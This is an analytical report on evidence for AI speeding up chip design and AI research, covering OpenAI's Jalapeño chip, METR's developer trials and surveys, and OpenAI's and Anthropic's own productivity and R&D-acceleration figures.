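The claim that AI halved the usual development time rests on Ho's estimate that such a chip used to take "18 months to two years, roughly". A nine-month project is 2 to 2.7 times as fast, but Ho doesn't say when his 18 to 24 months begin. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives the same range for designing a chip from scratch, which would normally include the architecture. Jalapeño took about a year from architecture concept to tape-out, so on that basis it was only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as usual. Counting from the first hires, it was 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast, although this comparison is harsh because an established chip company wouldn't have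 had to recruit a team first.

Some evidence also supports Ho's version. SiMa.ai, the Synopsys customer mentioned earlier, took 18 months just to get from RTL to tape-out. Ho adds that projects in his old baseline often reused existing designs, whereas his team started with no code. Ho's project was fast by any of these counts. Shan and colleagues, who have seen many chip projects, call 16 months from first hire to tape-out extremely fast.

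It is much harder to say how much of this was due to AI. OpenAI didn't have a second team build the same chip without AI, and the project might have gone quickly for several other reasons.

Broadcom is probably the most important factor. Infobae reports that Broadcom handled most of the physical design and manufacturing with its own methods, and that OpenAI found its models much less useful for later tasks such as routing wires and arranging the layout. So OpenAI's models had a small role in the work that took up a large part of the nine months. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom also saves time by reusing its own logic in chips for different customers. This is consistent with Ho's remark about starting without a line of code if he meant OpenAI's part of the design.

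The team was also small and very good. TechSpot put its size at 40 people in 2025, and Infobae gives an average of fewer than 100 over the project, compared with the hundreds of engineers that Krishna and colleagues consider normal for a leading-edge chip. These counts seem to leave out Broadcom's engineers, so the saving in labour may be smaller than it looks. Shan and colleagues, who believe AI sped up the design, also credit the team's skill, its pragmatic decisions and a lot of money. They note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer with less success. Since results can vary this much between capable companies, it is hard to attribute one project's speed to any single cause.

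Some of those pragmatic decisions made the chip easier to design. Ho says the team avoided 3D stacking, in which layers of silicon sit on top of one another, and co-packaged optics, which puts optical connections inside the chip's package. Photographs in Tom's Hardware show one large piece of computing silicon with a highly repetitive pattern, so engineers could probably design one section and copy it many times. Still, Jalapeño isn't simple. It is about as large as current manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, and it was among the first AI chips to use HBM4, the newest generation of fast memory.

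OpenAI may also have saved time by taping out before fully optimizing the design. A second version, called B0, was in the factory by August 2026 and delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first, A0. Tom's Hardware suggests that the large gain may point to oversights in A0, though it can't tell whether people or AI would have been responsible. Revising a chip is normal, and A0 worked well enough to run large models at its intended speed and power. But if OpenAI mainly deploys B0, then after November 2025 engineers were still designing the chip that customers will use, and the nine months don't include that work.

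The fast schedule does not seem to have produced a bad chip. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as comparison systems from Nvidia's previous generation. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the fairer comparison. They found that Jalapeño produced more output per unit of power than Rubin and roughly the same output per dollar, even though Jalapeño was not yet using a technique that had helped Rubin's score.

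AI very likely saved some time on Jalapeño, mainly in writing RTL, improving circuits and programming the finished chip. But Broadcom, a strong team and a cautious design also contributed to the 9 to 15 months saved against Ho's baseline, so that figure is closer to an upper limit on AI's contribution than an estimate of it. Ho would not promise nine months for the next chip and said only that it should go faster than it would without AI. He also says that no engineers lost their jobs to the models, and that the final checks before tape-out used standard EDA tools because there is "no real alternative today".

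### AMD's chips

In November 2026, OpenAI reported applying the same approach to another company's chips. Its model rewrote RTL for AMD's next flagship GPU and improved power, performance and area (PPA) by up to 14% over designs that AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised. The model used Synopsys tools to check that each rewritten block still behaved like the original and to measure its PPA. A block with an existing, trusted version suits AI well because the tools can compare the old and new circuits directly.

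OpenAI describes the result as "roughly a year of progress achieved in less than 5 months". Taken literally, this would make progress at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it converted a percentage into a year. It presumably compared the gain with how much AMD's designs normally improve in a year, but the 14% is the best result, and the average across the GPU could be much lower. PPA also combines three measurements, and improving one often worsens another. OpenAI has not said how much of the 14% came from each.

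Even if the conversion is fair, AMD won't necessarily finish its GPU seven months early. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing the result as "roughly an additional year of progress". The word "additional" suggests that the models improved a design after AMD's engineers had done their usual work on it. In that case, AMD would release a better chip on the planned date. It could instead finish sooner by stopping once the design met its original targets, but only if the tape-out was waiting on those targets. Neither company has reported an earlier tape-out.

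AMD has confirmed less than the headline figure suggests. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, wrote that she was proud of "these fantastic results", but the post that Asianet Newsable quotes contains no numbers. OpenAI says that AMD verified gains of less than 10% in important blocks of its next flagship CPU, a general-purpose processor, but is less clear about whether AMD verified the 14% for the GPU. OpenAI also reports that AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing and added others to the files for future chips. This may be the strongest evidence in the announcement, since AMD would take a large risk by putting circuits it didn't trust into a commercial product. But it is evidence that the changes are sound, not of how much they improve the chip.

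Both companies also benefit from good news about the partnership. OpenAI (2025) announced that it will install AMD GPUs that draw six gigawatts of power and that it received the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages, with some of the conditions tied to AMD's share price. AMD is therefore not an independent judge of OpenAI's claims, though that is no reason to think the figures are false. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the work, because the designs are secret and, as Tom's Hardware notes, OpenAI has not disclosed which models it used.

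### GPT-Synopsys and the next projects

OpenAI's models helped least with the later stages of Jalapeño's design, which depend heavily on EDA tools. OpenAI and Synopsys are training a model called GPT-Synopsys to use these tools. If it could run the layout tools, read their reports and correct the design, it might shorten stages that Broadcom handled with its own methods on Jalapeño. OpenAI's announcement contains no results for the model, and its test on PicoRV32 and Ibex did not include physical layout.

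OpenAI's second chip may provide a better test of how much time AI saves than its first. According to Tom's Hardware, the second chip was approaching tape-out in September 2026, and Infobae reports that OpenAI wants to use AI in more stages this time, including verification and physical design. The team now has experience and code from the first chip, so a faster schedule wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. But if OpenAI published how long each stage took on both chips, outsiders could at least see whether the largest savings came in the stages where it had added AI.

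Other companies may soon have projects to compare. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wants to design its own chips, according to Axios. Clive Chan, a key engineer on Jalapeño, had moved to Anthropic's hardware team in June, Tom's Hardware reports.

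## How much faster do engineers and researchers work with AI, according to outside studies?

OpenAI had no second team building Jalapeño without AI, so nobody can tell how much time its models saved. Researchers can make that comparison in experiments on smaller tasks, usually with software developers, many of whom use AI every day and whose work leaves detailed records. Programming is only part of AI research, but outsiders have measured it better than the other parts.

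### METR's trial in early 2025

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

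Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers defined the tasks before the flip, so they couldn't pick which ones to do with AI. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks in all, which took two hours on average, and reported how long they spent on each.

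Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had worked only about 0.84 times as fast. Outside experts were even further off, as economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

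The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% time saving that the developers thought they had made.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI also slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still help a lot with small new projects or unfamiliar code.

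It is less clear why the developers didn't notice. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that it also took less time. They may also have been impressed by how much code they produced. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that ten of the developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. A study that counted lines of code could therefore have reported a large gain from the same work.

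The models in this trial are long out of date, so the 19% shouldn't be used as an estimate for 2026. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters, because many of the newer estimates rely on what people say about their own work.

### Why the follow-up gave no clean answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete whole tasks on their own. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks and found that with AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

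*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged. This looks like a misreading of METR's plus and minus signs, because the estimate went from 19% more time with AI to 18% less.

METR doesn't trust the new estimates either. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

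A trial understates how much time AI saves when developers keep the work it speeds up most out of the trial. Suppose two developers each have ten tasks, and each task would take four hours without AI. For the first developer, AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 75% on the other two. For the second, it saves half the time on every task. Using AI for all 20 tasks, they would need 50.8 hours instead of 80, a saving of 36.5%. But the second developer refuses to join the trial, and the first submits only the eight tasks where AI helps least. The trial therefore finds a saving of 10%, which is correct for those eight tasks, but randomly choosing which of them use AI can't correct for the tasks that were left out.

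Some of this had already happened in 2025. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial admits holding back important or daunting tasks in case they had to be done without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore also be somewhat too pessimistic.

This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up most. They could know this even though they were badly wrong about AI's average effect in the first trial. The blogger TFD checked this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks, 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers' expectations therefore seem to predict somewhat where AI helps more, though TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a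 larger difference.

TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped those who benefited most in the data. This raised the saving to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but the estimate could still be too low if the missing tasks were mostly like the one that would take 20 hours by hand.

The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some developers for reasons unrelated to AI. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

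METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it sees its data as very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials that assign each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would reduce participants' incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

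### Speed and value in METR's survey

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. To measure speed, respondents compared the time their tasks took with the time the same tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, they estimated, for example, how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver something as valuable as last month's work.

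The answers can differ greatly when AI changes what people choose to do. For example, an academic might spend four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Those four hours would replace 120 hours of unaided work. Adding the other 36 hours gives 156, so the academic would have worked 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, the academic would never have spent three weeks on a website, and it may do little for the research.

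The median respondent reported being three times as fast. The median increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. When METR used the same wording to ask about different dates, the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

The value questions come closer to measuring researcher uplift than timed tasks do, because they cover a person's whole job. But people struggle to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. The answer for March 2025 is a reason for caution, because it is close to what developers in METR's first trial thought they were gaining from AI while it was slowing them down. The survey covered different people, who may really have gained that much or may have made the same mistake.

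METR has doubts about the answers. It looked closely at seven people who claimed on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect public work by two of them, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views. Even so, METR considers a twofold increase in value plausible.

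### What 41 Codex contributors produced

Another way to avoid self-reports is to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) did this for 5,305 records of its own staff using Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the hours that the seven staff members spent. METR called this a soft upper bound and believed the true gain was substantially lower.

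Epoch AI adapted the method to study people who build AI products, examining 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to make each accepted change by hand. Epoch AI divided the middle estimate among the days on which the contributor had recorded work on the change, then added up each contributor's hours for each day.

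| Quarter | Days with recorded work, all contributors | Share with at least 12 hours of unaided work | Share with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column counts days on which a contributor produced more than a skilled engineer could have by hand, even without sleeping. The share of such days rose from 2% to 8% year on year, but the 2% represents just two days in the spring of 2025, so the later figures are a better guide. The share stayed at around 1% for the rest of 2025 and then rose sharply in early 2026.

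Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper bound on the time saved, for much the same reason that the academic's website exaggerates the benefit of AI. Suppose a contributor uses Codex to add a feature that would have taken 30 hours by hand. Without AI, the contributor might have written a simpler version in five hours or skipped the feature altogether. The models still count 30 hours, because they estimate the time needed to reproduce exactly what the contributor built.

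The estimates are also rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. The dates could be misleading too, because someone who works on a change for three days but records it only on the last day appears to have done all the work that day. The table doesn't give an average speed-up. On about 75% of the days in the latest quarter, the estimated work came to less than 12 hours.

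### One company's attempt to double its output

Company records can show whether people deliver more over a longer period. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the shared code. The company provided its records but took no part in the analysis.

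The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The developers used Cursor and later mainly Claude Code. Three new Claude models came out during the study (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), but the logs don't show which developers used which model.

Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Because some of this growth may have been unrelated to AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The gain was about 12% at first and grew as developers used AI more.

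Unlike METR, He and colleagues couldn't assign AI at random. Heavy use of AI may make developers more productive, but productive developers may also use AI more because they have more to do. Two stricter methods, which compared each new user only with people who had not yet started, found average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods underestimate a benefit that grows over time. Their data support some gain from AI, but not a precise figure. The company was an unusually good place to use AI, with no limit on spending, so they regard their estimates as an upper bound on what an average company could expect.

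The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The developers therefore seem to have produced more code, though these figures don't measure how useful it was.

Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects, the increase was 12% and could have been due to chance. This difference may partly explain why METR's first trial found a slowdown, since its developers worked on projects about ten years old on average.

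The extra code created a problem for reviewers, because the company's pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, so there was no obvious collapse in quality. But according to *Vibe Coding*, the analytics company Faros AI found in a panel of 22,000 developers that review times, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster than individual output by May 2026. The study by He and colleagues had no data on incidents, so the same could have happened at their company without appearing in the results.

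### More code, few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, shows the gap between writing code and finishing a product even more clearly. It analysed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The researchers work at universities, but Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells the Copilot programming assistant, supplied some of the data.

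The study paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people using AI privately. It covered autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, as well as agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently. The table gives the estimates for developers who used all three. A commit is a small recorded change to the code, and a release is a version that the developer makes available to users.

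| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows it. This measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. Without a matching increase in human work, extra code would be useless at an elasticity of zero and helps only a little at 0.25. In their model, even unlimited AI-written code would therefore raise final output by only a limited amount.

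The large gains at the top of the table call for some caution. Each figure averages individual percentage changes, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two has the same weight as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. AI had a larger effect on less active developers, which pulls up the average. The estimate for releases covers only the minority of developers who had already released something before they adopted the tools. People may also start using a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would inflate the estimates. The researchers checked for this by studying the adoption of two tools without AI and found very small effects.

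Demirer and colleagues also looked for finished products in four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to find an audience, and the data can't show which.

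### Would researchers at frontier companies gain as much?

None of these studies randomly assigned AI to researchers at a frontier company. Epoch AI's sample is probably the closest, but working on Codex, a product built around models, is different from finding better ways to train models. All the data are from before July 2026, so they don't measure what newer models have added.

Researchers at these companies could gain more than the developers in the outside studies. They can use new models early, and He and colleagues found larger gains among heavy users and in newer code. But producing more code may help researchers less than it helps developers, because once the code for an experiment is written, someone still has to run it on scarce chips and interpret the result.

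A test by METR comes closer to this kind of work. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,400. METR then let AI agents try to improve an existing record by themselves and measured their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a human.

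After METR had spent more than $10,000, the agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but they were small compared with what people had already achieved. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks a better setup would have needed fewer experiments.

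These agents worked alone, and a researcher with an agent might do much better. METR would ideally compare people working on such problems with and without AI, but it says this is difficult to organise. A trial inside an AI company would have the same selection problem as METR's follow-up, and some researchers would have to work without tools they now rely on. METR recommends that AI companies at least run better surveys, with questions about value instead of speed. It suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers than the people doing the work.

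## What do the AI companies report about their own research?

OpenAI and Anthropic can see far more of their researchers' work than outsiders can, and in 2026 both companies published some of their measurements. They chose what to count and collected nearly all of the figures themselves. Most of the figures measure AI use or code output, both of which are easier to measure than how much sooner AI makes the next model arrive.

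### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's research organisation used coding agents up to mid-August. OpenAI counts everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

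These amounts are based on the API prices that OpenAI charges outside developers, so its own costs are presumably lower. A customer who spent $600 on each of 250 working days would pay $150,000 a year. That is heavy use, but the bill also includes the agents' unsuccessful attempts.

OpenAI also compares the time agents spend running with the time people spend working. It counts eight hours of running time as one agent-workday, and found that by mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours each reaches three agent-workdays, but hasn't necessarily done three extra days of useful work. If two agents attempt the same fix and only one succeeds, the hours of both count. The ratio also covers the whole organisation, and a minority of staff probably accounts for most of the agents' hours, since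 the heaviest users spend more than ten times as much as the median researcher.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew significantly over the period. The added computing power might have let researchers run many more experiments without any help from AI. More experiments also don't mean more progress if the extra ones are small or badly chosen.

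OpenAI's researchers now post less often in an internal channel where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. One team has also stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. This is more convincing than the spending figures because it shows work that people no longer have to do.

### What OpenAI means by a "research intern"

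In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it now says it has reached it. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and decided that it had succeeded. The definition also doesn't include a minimum success rate for these tasks.

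OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed for each task that researchers gave to agents, and then to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. These rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine.

Agents still needed help with the longer tasks. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken someone four to eight hours. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent may still save most of a day, but someone has to notice that the agent has gone wrong, which limits how many agents one person can supervise. These tasks are also shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition, and the company says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

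OpenAI also sorted the text the agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were doing more of everything, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal share.

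The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, though, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's description of who makes the decisions is better evidence. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

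OpenAI doesn't convert these measures into an overall R&D speed-up. It expects progress to grow more slowly than they do, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and computing power will remain limited.

### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) similarly reports that, as of May, the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic accepted into its shared codebase. Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

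Output per person has risen just as sharply. Anthropic measures it in lines of code merged per contributor per day, where a contributor is anyone who has contributed in the past twelve months. According to Kwa, who used these data to estimate researcher uplift, the figure was 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

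Anthropic says that the figure of 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The developers in METR's first trial also wrote more lines per task with AI, even though they took longer to finish. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent rise at Anthropic, because AI was already writing most of the company's code when the figure was 2.5, and newer models don't seem much more verbose.

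If contributors merge 8 times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times everything they used to merge. People probably don't write more code by hand now than they did before they had agents. Anthropic's explanation is that its system misses some of Claude's code and that the remaining 20% includes code that other software generates automatically, so Claude's share may be well above 80%.

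Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That estimate is an upper bound on the labour saved, like the hours in Epoch AI's study of Codex.

Anthropic says that human review of all this code has become a bottleneck, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

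### Tests of research skill

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The revised code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

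The multiples exaggerate the difference in time saved. If the original code took 52 minutes to run, the researcher's version would take 13 minutes and Mythos Preview's would take one, so the researcher would save 39 minutes and the model 51.

Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training. METR's NanoGPT test supports this warning, since the best agents found only small improvements in code that people had already optimised. Expert engineers have worked on the code for frontier training runs for years, so it is probably more like the NanoGPT code than the code in Anthropic's test. Anthropic's test is still useful for comparing models, because the task stays the same.

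Anthropic also tested its models' judgement. It found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, for example while trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion as better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

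Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly. For another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In real work, nobody knows in advance which kind of moment it is, so a researcher who always followed the model's advice would avoid some detours but also give up many good decisions.

Agents did much better on a project with a clear score. Anthropic had them study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the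 scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

### What the staff think

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra work people take on because AI makes it easy. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

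METR also had doubts about an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in a February 2026 risk report to argue that its models weren't yet close to automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, the way it framed the questions and its coarse answer options.

Staff estimates have since risen considerably. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR collected new ones in autumn 2026 through interviews and informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The increase from March's figure of 4 may be smaller than it looks, because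 the 4 is a median, while the 12 is an average, which a few very high answers can raise.

### How much of the work does Claude lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of each research task AI does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

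Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were active on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overestimate another model's contribution, or miss guidance that a researcher gave in conversation with a colleague. People could test this by rating a sample of the same tasks.

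The index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. A task led by Claude would count as level 4 whether it took an hour instead of three days or the supervisor needed almost as long to check the result as to do the task alone.

The share could also rise without Claude becoming more capable. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month and Claude leads 10 of them. Because those 10 now take little effort, the team starts doing 40 tasks of that kind a month, along with the same 90 others. Claude's share rises from 10% to 31%, although it leads no new kind of task. How much this affects the index depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. This effect could explain part of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

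### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that comes much closer to measuring R&D speed-up than any of these measures. The system card for Mythos Preview (the document on the model's abilities and risks, released with it) describes the threshold as a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress". The doubling therefore has to last, and it has to come from AI rather than from hiring more researchers or buying more chips.

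Overall progress also depends on computing power, so staff can report producing 4 times as much while the company remains below the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card that it was still well short of a doubling, and that AI was mainly speeding up engineering, with less effect on research judgement. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind this estimate, as Kwa notes, so outsiders can't check how it separates AI's contribution from everything else that changed.

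Anthropic's estimates rose over the following months. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

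METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an investigation of about 11 weeks that used internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

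A pace 1.9 times the old one is close to a doubling, but the threshold counts only the part of the increase that comes from AI. If AI caused two-thirds of the 0.9 increase, it would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the old one on its own, which is below the threshold. If AI caused all of the increase and the true pace was near the top of METR's interval, Anthropic would be well above the threshold.

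In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to thezvi, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic changed its position within days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two of its documents from November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, but calls this assessment uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress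 and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But this makes the November decision partly a forecast. It shows that Anthropic expects AI to double the pace of its progress, but it is not a measurement showing that AI already has.

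### Which figures can outsiders check?

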